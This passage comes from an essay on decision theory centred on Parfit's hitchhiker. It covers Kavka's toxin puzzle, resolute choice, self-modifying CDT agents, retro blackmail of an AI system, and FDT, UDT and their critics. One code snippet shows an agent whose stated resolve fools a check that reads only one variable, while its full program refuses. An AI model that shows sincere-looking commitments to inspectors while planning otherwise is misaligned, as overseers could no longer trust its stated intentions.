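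Readers of Chappell's post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which retells the threat-ignorer story, similarly argued that it is easy to invent a demon who rewards people for reasoning badly, and that nobody thinks this makes bad reasoning good. One commenter replied that the decision theories under attack are meant for situations in which others care only about what an agent does, not why. That is true of the driver, but also of the man with the bomb, so the reply doesn't make dying for a coconut easier to accept.

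### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that separates intending to do something from doing it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you do intend to, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you change your mind.

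The million is worth far more than a day of illness, so you have good reason to form the intention to drink the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Kavka thought that a rational person who knows this can't form the intention, and so can't win the money. Gauthier thought that a rational person can form the intention and should then drink the toxin. His test supports this, because someone who drinks it is still better off than if she had never formed the intention.

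The hitchhiker also does best to make a commitment and then not carry it out. But Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that the billionaire rewards an intention, whereas the driver responds to what she thinks the agent will do. We can turn one case into the other by having the billionaire predict at midnight whether you will drink. If he always judges correctly, the results are these:

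| What you do | If he rewards the intention | If he rewards the predicted act |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | $1,000,000 and a day of illness |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Don't intend to drink at midnight, but drink anyway | A day of illness | $1,000,000 and a day of illness |

In Kavka's version, someone who always does what is best at the time should form the intention before midnight, if she can, and drop it afterwards. This doesn't work in the other version, because the billionaire foresees that she will drop it.

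Barnes (1997) makes a similar distinction in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*. In "behaviour games", such as Newcomb's problem, the reward depends on a prediction of what the player will do. In "disposition games", such as the toxin puzzle, it depends on the player's present state of mind. Barnes argues that Gauthier's followers do slightly better in behaviour games, while orthodox players do much better in disposition games. In the toxin puzzle, an orthodox player can deliberately give herself a kind of weakness of will. Her resolve to drink the toxin is strong enough at midnight to count as an intention, but she can overcome it by the afternoon and avoid drinking, whereas a follower of Gauthier drinks. Learning to control her resolve in this way takes effort, but she can use the skill in many games.

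Barnes objects to the usual assumption that the players are perfectly rational. Under that assumption, orthodox players cannot make themselves slightly irrational, which would be a useful skill, so the assumption is less generous to the orthodox theory than it seems.

Barnes classifies Parfit's hitchhiker as a disposition game, which makes sense if the driver only looks for a blush. Greene disagrees because the hitchhiker's state of mind matters to the driver only if it helps her predict whether he will pay. She might even stop for a man who plans not to pay if she thinks he will change his mind.

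Greene seems right about any driver who wants her money, and the difference is easy to see in code. This program has the skill that Barnes describes:

```
if observation == "in the desert":
    resolve = "pay"
if observation == "in the city":
    resolve = "refuse"
    return resolve
```

The agent's commitment to pay is sincere in the desert, so it would pass a lie detector that checks only the variable "resolve". But a driver who reads the whole program would see that the agent will refuse to pay once it reaches town, and would leave it behind.

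### Resolute choice

In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen set out his theory of resolute choice, a way of keeping commitments that doesn't require weakness of will. A resolute agent works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later chooses to act on that resolve. A resolute hitchhiker sees in the desert that the best plan includes paying. In the city it pays because it resolved to, even though it would refuse if it considered only what happens from then on.

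Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, objected that this ignores the agent's place in time. When the moment comes to act, the agent controls only what happens from then on, so it can no longer choose the whole plan. A resolute hitchhiker would give up $1,000 for the sake of a rescue it can no longer affect.

Bratman thought people should sometimes stick to a plan even when they feel like abandoning it, and he suggested asking whether they would later regret giving it up. A person who has resolved to stop after one glass of wine may want a second more than anything when it is offered, but she will be sorry the next morning, which gives her a reason to stick to her plan. The person who pours away the toxin has no such regret, and neither does the hitchhiker who keeps the $1,000, given that the payoffs leave out guilt.

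Greene makes a different objection, that resolute choice doesn't always get the agent rescued. Suppose the driver studies the traveller through binoculars and decides whether to stop before he knows she is there. He has had no chance to resolve to pay, so McClennen's theory gives him no reason to pay once he is in the city. If the driver can foresee this, she won't stop.

### Is rationality what gets an agent rescued?

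Greene thinks a good theory of rationality should make agents who follow it successful, given what they believe. The usual reply, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis made about Newcomb's problem, is that if a predictor rewards irrational people, their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

Greene answers that the driver doesn't reward irrationality. A traveller who would suffer terribly from guilt if he refused has an ordinary reason to pay, so in rescuing him the driver rewards a rational choice. If he were likely to refuse irrationally, she would leave him. She cares only about the $1,000, and she may think that paying is rational.

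Greene also gives an everyday case in which one person is both the hitchhiker and the driver who predicts what the hitchhiker will do. A runner who usually does four laps of the park can't face them today, so she makes a deal with herself to do three. The deal gets her out of the house only if she believes she will keep it. But she knows that after three laps she will probably think a fourth is the best thing to do. If this self-knowledge leads her to predict that she will run it, she stays at home and gets no exercise.

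These examples show that the driver isn't punishing rationality as such, but they don't establish that an agent already in the city should pay. Greene measures success from before the prediction, when agents that pay have better prospects. If we measure it from the moment of choice, agents that refuse do better, because among those that reach the city, they leave with $1,000 more. We need a reason to prefer the earlier starting point other than the fact that paying looks better from there.

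### Agents that can bind themselves

Causal decision theorists can accept that refusing to pay is rational and still tell the agent to prevent itself from refusing by precommitting, which means taking a step in advance that fixes or changes what it will later do. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who can't bind themselves in this way can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no fault of the theory they follow. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the general idea the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

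In their main example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. Each slice is worth taking, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is far worse than going without the apple. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after, say, the twentieth slice, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

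Meacham rejects the principle, and Greene gives a simple argument against it. An agent with enough charm could persuade the driver to take it to the city even if she predicted it wouldn't pay. It doesn't follow that a lack of charm is why other agents die in the desert, or that their decision theory is blameless. The ability to bind oneself would also solve the problem, but the man in Parfit's story doesn't have it.

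An agent that can edit its own source code can commit itself in advance, at least some of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Before the copying, the agent can see that a change to its code will appear in both copies, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it can't edit its code until after the copying, it sees no way to affect the other copy and leaves its code alone. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get 1 instead of 2.

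The hitchhiker's position changes in the same way. Suppose the driver will copy the agent's code at noon, study it and then decide whether to stop. At eleven o'clock, a CDT agent will change its last line to "pay", because this causes the driver to read a program that pays. If the agent first considers the change at one o'clock, the driver already has her copy. The agent then thinks that rewriting itself can't affect her decision and would only cost it $1,000 if she stops, so it leaves its code alone. She can tell from the noon code that it won't rewrite itself, so she drives on.

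Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do well in such problems if they begin after the rewrite, but not if they began before it. Anyone with an old copy of its code can exploit this.

### Retro blackmail

Their example of such exploitation, retro blackmail, builds on a simpler case. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly from its code has written a virus that would cost him and the system at least $150 million each. The system can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher doesn't want to lose money, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

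Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. A CDT agent that knows the researcher is about to steal its code will therefore rewrite itself to refuse.

In retro blackmail, the researcher has already stolen the agent's original code. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. If the agent were going to rewrite itself to refuse to pay, he could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus.

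But the CDT agent assumes it can no longer affect the researcher's prediction. If the demand is coming anyway, an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher gets his money. Depending on how the agent models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from installing the change, since it expects the change to cost $50 million.

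Soares and Fallenstein's first remedy is to have the agent choose a policy before taking any observation into account. The agent then asks which response to a released virus would be best overall, rather than what to do now that the virus is out, and so it refuses. This solves the simpler case without the agent rewriting its own code. They argue that it isn't enough for retro blackmail if the agent still evaluates policies by their causal effects, because a policy can't causally affect what the researcher finds in a copy he already has. They therefore want the agent to suppose that its algorithm gives a different output wherever it is used, as functional decision theory also does.

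### Acting as if one had bound oneself

Meacham's cohesive decision theory also does without binding. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that the agent might face. The agent follows the strategy that looks best by its initial credences, the probabilities it had before it learned anything about its situation. As Greene sets it out, the value of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × u(w)

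Here w is a way the world might turn out, u(w) is its utility, and ic(w : s) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows s. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has a causal version and an evidential version.

If the driver's decision is still open under the agent's initial credences, a strategy that includes paying has a much higher value than one that doesn't. The agent therefore pays in the city, even if it never made a promise, formed a resolution or changed its code.

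Greene objects that removing the agent's evidence is not the same as moving it back in time. An agent with no evidence at all doesn't know whether the driver has already made her prediction. Let q be its initial credence that she hasn't. If she is almost perfectly accurate, a plan to pay gains about $999,000 when the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 when it is already too late. The agent should pay only if

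q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

so q must be above 0.001. If the driver wanted $500,000, q would have to be above 0.5. It is hard to say what q should be for an agent that knows nothing, and strange that whether to pay a driver should depend on it.

Greene's alternative, "inceptive maximization", tells an agent to follow the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning. The agent may still use what it has since learned, such as how accurate the driver is. Greene considers counting from the beginning of the agent's life, but prefers the beginning of everything, because otherwise a prediction made just before the agent existed would count differently from one made just after. Starting there would also cover a driver who had an old copy of the agent's code. But the agent then has to evaluate a plan from a time when it didn't exist and couldn't have planned anything.

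Both theories also face the problem raised by the coconut case. Suppose the blackmailing researcher is only 99% accurate. An agent that would pay receives the demand 99% of the time and loses $99 million on average, while one that would refuse receives it 1% of the time and loses $1.5 million on average. Refusing is clearly the better policy, but an agent that follows it will sometimes find that the virus is already out, and will then lose $150 million when it could have lost $100 million by paying. If the agent is right to refuse even then because refusing was the best policy from the start, the threat-ignorer is right to keep his coconut for the same reason.

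## Does the rescue depend on what the agent's program outputs?

The driver based her decision to stop on a prediction of what the agent's program would return in the city, where the agent is now about to run that program. Nothing the agent does there can affect her earlier decision, but functional decision theory (FDT) treats the connection between her prediction and the program's output as a reason to pay.

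### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, although no signal passes between them. They agree because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, meaning two events vary together because both depend on the output of the same computation.

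If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree, so the shared history of calculators on Earth isn't needed to explain the match. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence, because if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

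A driver who works out what the agent's program returns is like the second calculator. If she makes no mistakes, her answer matches the agent's act, because both depend on the same function. The lesion in the smoking problem doesn't compute anyone's decision, so an FDT agent ignores its correlation with smoking and smokes.

In XOR blackmail, the termite letter case, the output of the owner's program affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. An owner who would pay loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound and gains nothing when it has termites, so an FDT agent refuses to pay.

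### Setting the output instead of the act

FDT tells the agent to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

E(U | do(F(o) = a))

Here F is the function that the agent's program computes, o is what the agent has observed, and U is utility. CDT instead uses do(A = a), which sets the physical act without changing the past. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

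At the cash machine, the agent sets the output of its procedure on the input "in the city". Everything that depends on that output changes with it, including the driver's prediction and so whether the agent ever arrives. With a 99% accurate driver, the two suppositions have these values:

E(U | do(F("in the city") = pay)) = −$10,990

E(U | do(F("in the city") = refuse)) = −$990,000

The FDT agent pays. It compares the average outcomes for agents who pay and agents who don't, calculated before anyone knows whether the driver will stop, and it still uses these averages after she has stopped.

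The accuracy threshold of about 50.03% follows if we write p for the driver's accuracy. Paying is better if

−1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) > −1,000,000p

Collecting the terms in p gives 1,999,000p > 1,000,000, so p must be above about 0.50025. The threshold is close to one half because the fare is tiny compared with the value of the agent's life. If the driver wanted $500,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for paying to be better than refusing. If she wanted the full $1,000,000, paying would not be better at any accuracy.

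This calculation assumes that the driver is equally good at recognizing both kinds of agent. Suppose instead that she is soft-hearted and rescues 99% of agents that would pay and 95% of those that would refuse. Refusing is then worth −$50,000, so an FDT agent still pays. It refuses only if she rescues more than about 98.9% of refusers, because paying then raises its chance of rescue too little to justify the payment.

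### What the agent does with the news that it is safe

When CDT and EDT agents see the city, they rule out every possibility in which they are still in the desert. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing. If its program also had to choose something in the desert, F("in the desert") would be a separate variable, which the agent would set while it was there. When the agent sees the cash machine, it knows to set F("in the city"), but it doesn't rule out the cases in which it never arrives.

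As a result, when an FDT agent imagines refusing to pay, it imagines that it probably died in the desert, even though it can see the street around it. The agent still knows where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined situations to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to weigh its options and doesn't have to believe. The agent uses the −$990,000 to compare refusing with paying, not to forecast what will happen if it refuses.

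Two older theories also recommend paying. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT, 2010) lets the agent update its beliefs in the usual way, so the agent accepts that it is in the city. Arbital explains that the agent then supposes its algorithm had returned "refuse" in the city, and concludes that it would have died in the desert, because the driver would have predicted the refusal and left it there.

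Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same act without asking what would have happened to an agent that is already safe. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, represents the world as a program that runs the agent's program, S, as a part of itself. The hitchhiker case would look like this:

```
def world():
    if driver_predicts(S, "in the city") == "pay":
        if S("in the city") == "pay": return -1000
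        else:                         return 0
    else: return -1000000
```

The agent looks for every place where the world depends on what S returns for its current input, then picks the output that makes the whole program go best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version that chooses a complete policy f before it receives any input. The value of a policy is

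EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy once and then looks up what it prescribes for whatever it observes. Here the best policy assigns "pay" to "in the city", and arriving there doesn't change that.

The two routes lead to different decisions in counterfactual mugging, another of Dai's examples. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the agent starts with $100, a policy of giving leaves it with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing. UDT therefore recommends giving even after the coin has landed heads. A TDT agent that has seen heads refuses, because the coin, unlike the driver's decision, doesn't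 depend on what its program returns. CDT and EDT agents also refuse, though they would have agreed to give if asked beforehand. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this kind of inconsistency as the motivation for UDT.

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it doesn't update on the coin either. Their preferred version also chooses whole policies, but as far as they can tell, this matters only in problems with several agents. The hitchhiker has only one observation to respond to, so choosing an output is equivalent to choosing a policy.

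### What the agent needs to know about itself

An FDT agent that understands its own reasoning will be nearly certain, say 99.99% sure, that its program returns "pay". It can then infer that the driver almost certainly predicted this, so it seems safe to refuse and keep the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reasoning imagines a different act without imagining a different program output. The agent can refuse only if its procedure returns "refuse", and the driver was predicting that same procedure. Refusing is therefore worth −$990,000 whether the agent is 50% or 99.99% confident that it will pay. They compare this with asking what would be different about elliptic curves if Fermat's last theorem were false, a question that someone sure of the theorem can still take seriously.

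This removes two of the problems that self-knowledge caused for EDT. An FDT agent can evaluate refusing even when it is certain that it will pay, because it sets the output instead of conditioning on it. The belief that only a hardware fault could make it refuse also gives it no reason to pay, because the correlation between refusing and a fault doesn't depend on what its program returns.

Here the agent uses its source code differently than it did in the desert. Dai imagines an AI that can read its own code and has to choose an output. It can't choose by running the code, Dai points out, because the question is what the code should be in the first place. Instead, the agent reads its code to find out what else in the world depends on the same output. It needs to recognize that the driver has analyzed this program, but it doesn't need to know what the program returns. Kleene's recursion theorem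 guarantees that the agent's model of the world can contain a variable for its own output without containing that output's value.

An agent can get this part of its self-knowledge wrong. If it mistakenly believes that the driver stops for everyone, it will see no connection between its output and the rescue, and it will refuse to pay. A driver who has read its code can foresee this refusal too.

### Supposing something impossible

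A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If the agent's program returns "pay" in the city, the claim that it returns "refuse" is false in the same way as the claim that 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159. FDT still requires the agent to suppose that the program returns "refuse". Yudkowsky and Soares think the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals, and Levinstein and Soares agree that FDT needs one.

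Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this gap is serious. He notes that in a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if the program had returned "refuse", the driver would have both abandoned the agent and rescued it. The same weakness produces spurious proofs.

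The agent also presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes that its program returns "refuse". Since basic arithmetic implies that the program returns "pay", the agent's beliefs then violate the laws of probability. Schwarz adds that it is unclear what else should change. If a program that refused to pay the driver would also refuse to repay a bank loan, for example, the agent might pay the driver because of the advantages of repaying the bank.

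Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two (that is, if the twin prime conjecture were false), even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. They add that an agent doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition. It only needs a way to tell how a prediction would change if the agent's output were different, which they say people are fairly good at.

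The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that hasn't finished analyzing its code, because it can still treat both outputs as open, as a mathematician does with an unsettled conjecture. An agent that has proved that its program returns "pay" is more like someone asked what would follow if seven were even.

Abram Demski, commenting on a critique by the philosopher William MacAskill, separates these two problems. He thinks that researchers have made real progress on how to be uncertain about mathematics, but that this progress hasn't yet produced the counterfactuals FDT needs. He calls the difficulty grave, but doubts that CDT avoids it. If the laws of physics fix what an agent will do, imagining a different act also means imagining something those laws rule out. Schwarz disagrees. He says that a causal decision theorist who imagines someone taking one box is imagining an ordinary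 possible situation in which that person's decision function returned "one box".

For now, FDT avoids the problem by taking the answer as an input. Its formula needs a graph of what depends on what, and someone has to draw an arrow from the program's output to the driver's prediction, but none from that output to the price of petrol. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a similar method for subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone finds one, the figure of −$990,000 can't be evidence that the rescue depends on the output, because the calculation assumes it does.

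### When do two processes compute the same thing?

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, questions whether there is any fact about which arrows to draw. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It might compute each sum and then reverse the sign, or it might run the same algorithm as ours in a country where the minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which it is doing. If so, nothing settles whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm either, and FDT has no definite implications.

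This example is a weaker objection than it seems. Suppose the driver's notebook uses "no" to mean that an agent will pay. Her entry still varies with what the agent's program returns, and so does her decision to stop. Dai's version of the idea allows for this because it covers any program with a logical connection to S, including one that returns only the first part of S's output. The agent needs to know that the driver's decision varies with its output, but they don't have to run the same algorithm.

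A more general form of MacAskill's worry remains. Under a loose enough interpretation, almost any complicated physical system computes almost anything. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's program, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined refusing to pay. Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out. He thinks we need such an account anyway if we believe that consciousness and suffering depend on which computations a brain performs, but needing one doesn't show that one exists.

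MacAskill also points out that a predictor can do well without studying anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor may only need to ask where someone comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, even though part of its appeal was that people wanted to justify taking one. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor goes only by eye colour. But they say that if Death looks up where someone will be in a reliable appointment book, the entries depend on that person's decision procedure, even though Death knows nothing about how the procedure works.

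For the hitchhiker, the difference matters when the driver judges agents by the company that wrote their programs. If the company's other programs have nothing in common with this one, an FDT agent in the city refuses to pay. But if they share its decision procedure, then supposing that this program's output were different means supposing that their record, and therefore the driver's prediction, would be different too. Demski suggests that, similarly, if a fairy tale heard in childhood by 10% of Scots is part of the reason for one person's choice, a different choice by that person might go with different choices by the rest of that 10%.

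MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how a predictor works could switch the right act from refusing to paying. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such switching points. The switch also matters less to an agent that is unsure how the driver makes her prediction. Paying gains the agent $979,010 if she bases her prediction on its program's output, and loses it at most $1,000 if she uses something unrelated. An FDT agent should therefore pay if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she uses its output.

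### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take the right-hand box, and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand one. If she had predicted that it would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb there. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict the agent's behaviour again.

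FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. If the agent's program returns "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the left box, so the agent saves $100. If it returns "right", the agent always pays $100. Returning "left" is therefore better as long as avoiding death by burning is worth less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to the agent.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It holds that an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. An agent in the city also has this knowledge, so under the principle it should refuse to pay. Anyone who thinks a purely self-interested hitchhiker should pay has therefore rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, and Bomb shows how much else they might have to accept as a result.

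*Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) replies that of a trillion trillion agents that would take the left-hand box, about one burns to death and all the others save $100. Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. He thinks it makes no sense to criticize the bet because we now know how the dice fell. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back the bet, the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box.

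The original story also doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on MacAskill's post notes that if the simulation saw no bomb, even UDT recommends taking the right-hand box when there is a bomb. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. The commenter adds that a selfish agent would still take the right-hand box, since only a real agent can burn, but that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box.

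Obeying Guaranteed Payoffs costs an agent $100 in Bomb and, on average, $979,010 in the hitchhiker case. This may explain why paying the driver seems reasonable to many people who would never take the box with the bomb. But FDT treats the two cases the same way. It recommends whichever output has the better average result, however bad the result is for the agent actually choosing.

### Procreation

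In Schwarz's counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and following that recommendation makes him miserable.

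Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 20, and never existing 0, and that there is a 90% probability that his father did what FDT recommends. Having children is then worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and not having them is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so an FDT agent has children. A CDT agent with the same kind of father is just as likely to exist but has no children, so his expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

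Defenders of FDT call this comparison unfair, because the CDT agent benefits from a father who followed FDT. If each father instead follows his son's theory, the CDT agent's father usually has no children either, and the CDT agent's average falls to 10, below the FDT agent's 18. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* disputes the charge of unfairness and argues that rational people can do worse because the world is rigged against them. Causal decision theorists give much the same answer to the objection that their agents die in the desert.

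Changing the fathers restores FDT's lead on average, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's complaint about the man in the original story, who already exists and won't make his existence more secure by having children. The same complaint applies to the hitchhiker, who is already in the city. But the man's case depends on somebody else's decision in a way the hitchhiker's doesn't. Schwarz stresses that FDT has the man suppose that the theory gives a different recommendation to everyone who follows it, including his father. Under FDT, the hitchhiker has a reason to pay even if it supposes a different output only for its own program, because the driver predicted what that program would do.

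### Do agents that pay do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. They say everyone can agree that it would be good news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange to hide textbooks from her for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse.

Schwarz replies that the result depends on which agents we compare, since agents that refuse to pay still do better among those that reach the city. He agrees that an engineer deciding what to build has reason to compare all the agents that meet the driver, but he says even an engineer shouldn't always choose FDT, since someone might set out to punish agents for using it. He would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Such an agent might pay the driver because it wanted her to have the money, though this changes the payoffs that make the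 case difficult.

To exclude deliberate punishment, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the result depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would looks unfair, even though it responds only to behaviour. Parfit's Hitchhiker seems fair by their standard, since the driver cares only about whether she will get her $1,000. But a causal decision theorist can object that the agent's result also depends on whether the driver stopped, which the agent can no longer control. Calling the problem fair assumes that the driver's decision counts as part of the agent's behaviour, which the two sides dispute.

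Demski offers a clearer standard. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents get into it, and that we should judge an agent by how well it does on average over that whole process. In the hitchhiker case, the process includes the driver's decision, so paying is best. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by his standard is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer.

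That reply works, and it gives "agents that pay do better" an exact meaning, but it doesn't explain why an agent that knows it is safe should choose by probabilities from before the rescue. Demski's best answer is that CDT and EDT agents would often choose to install something like FDT for later problems, while an FDT agent would keep its own theory. MacAskill can accept this. Under his alternative, Global CDT, we judge acts and kinds of agent separately by their effects, so it can be right to become an agent that pays and still wrong to pay. This is close to Parfit's view of the man in the desert.

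*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. It leaves the question of which acts are rational to academic decision theory, and proposes that people make a "great commitment" now to do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to in advance. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays, while admitting that paying is irrational. According to the post, commitment theory makes the same recommendations as FDT but doesn't claim that burning to death in Bomb is rational.

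According to the post, such a commitment comes too late to affect predictions already made, but this hardly matters for people because few predictors have studied anyone closely enough. It matters more for a program, because someone may have an old copy of its code, as in retro blackmail. An FDT agent still pays a driver who has such a copy, provided that the old code already followed FDT.

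## Would a different choice have meant a different program?

Under FDT, a hitchhiker whose program returns "pay" has to suppose that the same program, given the same input, returns "refuse". The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that anyone can make good sense of this supposition. She proposes two ways to avoid it. In one, a hitchhiker that refused to pay would have had a different program all along.

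### Taylor's robot

Taylor imagines an agent that studies physics and discovers that it is a robot with source code "A". It can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A returns X, as expected. But when it was choosing, the robot felt that it could have taken Y, and it would like to go on believing this. The belief leads to a contradiction:

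1. If the robot could have taken Y, then it does take Y in some possible world with the same laws of physics.
2. In that world, A returns Y on the robot's observations.
3. But what A returns on those observations is a fixed result of computation, and the robot has checked that it is X.
4. So in that world A returns both X and Y.

Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot can reason about this world only until it finds the contradiction. A robot with more computing power would find it sooner.

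Asking what a program would do with a different input raises no such difficulty. We can read PAYER, the two-line program that pays in the city, and see that it has no instruction for the desert. The difficulty arises only when we keep the program and input fixed but change the output. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek counts the need for a theory of counterpossibles among FDT's main challenges. Taylor's case also assumes that the robot is deterministic and knows its code. A robot that didn't know its code could treat both outputs as open.

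### Counterfactual nonrealism

Under Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. The robot has one sequence of observations and acts. Before it acts, it has several options only in the sense that it doesn't know which act it will perform. It works out what must follow if it takes X and what must follow if it takes Y, then picks the act with the best guaranteed result. After it acts and knows that A returns X, every statement beginning "if I took Y" is vacuously true because it didn't take Y.

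Suppose a hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, reads its own program and finds PAYER. It now knows that it will pay. On this view, "if I refuse, I keep $1,000" is true, but so is "if I refuse, I die in the desert", so neither helps it decide, and there is nothing more to say about refusing.

If the program is long and the hitchhiker hasn't worked out what it returns, both paying and refusing are still open. But the hitchhiker knows that it is safe, so it refuses, because paying would cost $1,000 and refusing would cost nothing, though refusing would mean that the driver had misread it. Taylor thinks that nonrealism fits most naturally with timeless decision theory, because the agent updates on what it has seen. But in Yudkowsky's version of that theory, the agent concludes that it should pay only by supposing that its program had a different output, and a nonrealist has given up doing that.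 Taylor's own nonrealist theory resembles EDT, and she accepts that an agent following it pays in XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein defend a related restriction in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025). They think a decision theory should not make an agent consider events she takes to be impossible. They therefore prefer the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to Leonard Savage's. Jeffrey–Bolker treats acts as events the agent can make true, while Savage treats them as functions from states of the world to outcomes. On this view, if a hitchhiker is certain it will pay, refusing would not be among the options it evaluates.

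The main problem with nonrealism, in Taylor's view, is that it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. The hitchhiker at the cash machine may still think both acts are possible, but the driver finished analyzing its code at noon and knows that it will pay. For her, every claim about what follows from a refusal is trivially true, so she can't say whether the hitchhiker is choosing well. She can't compare the options even though she knows more, which weakens one reader's reply that the two perspectives aren't equal because whoever knows more is more likely to be right. Nonrealism also leaves proof-based agents vulnerable to spurious proofs, and Taylor agrees that the usual remedy faces the Troll Bridge problem.

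### A different program all along

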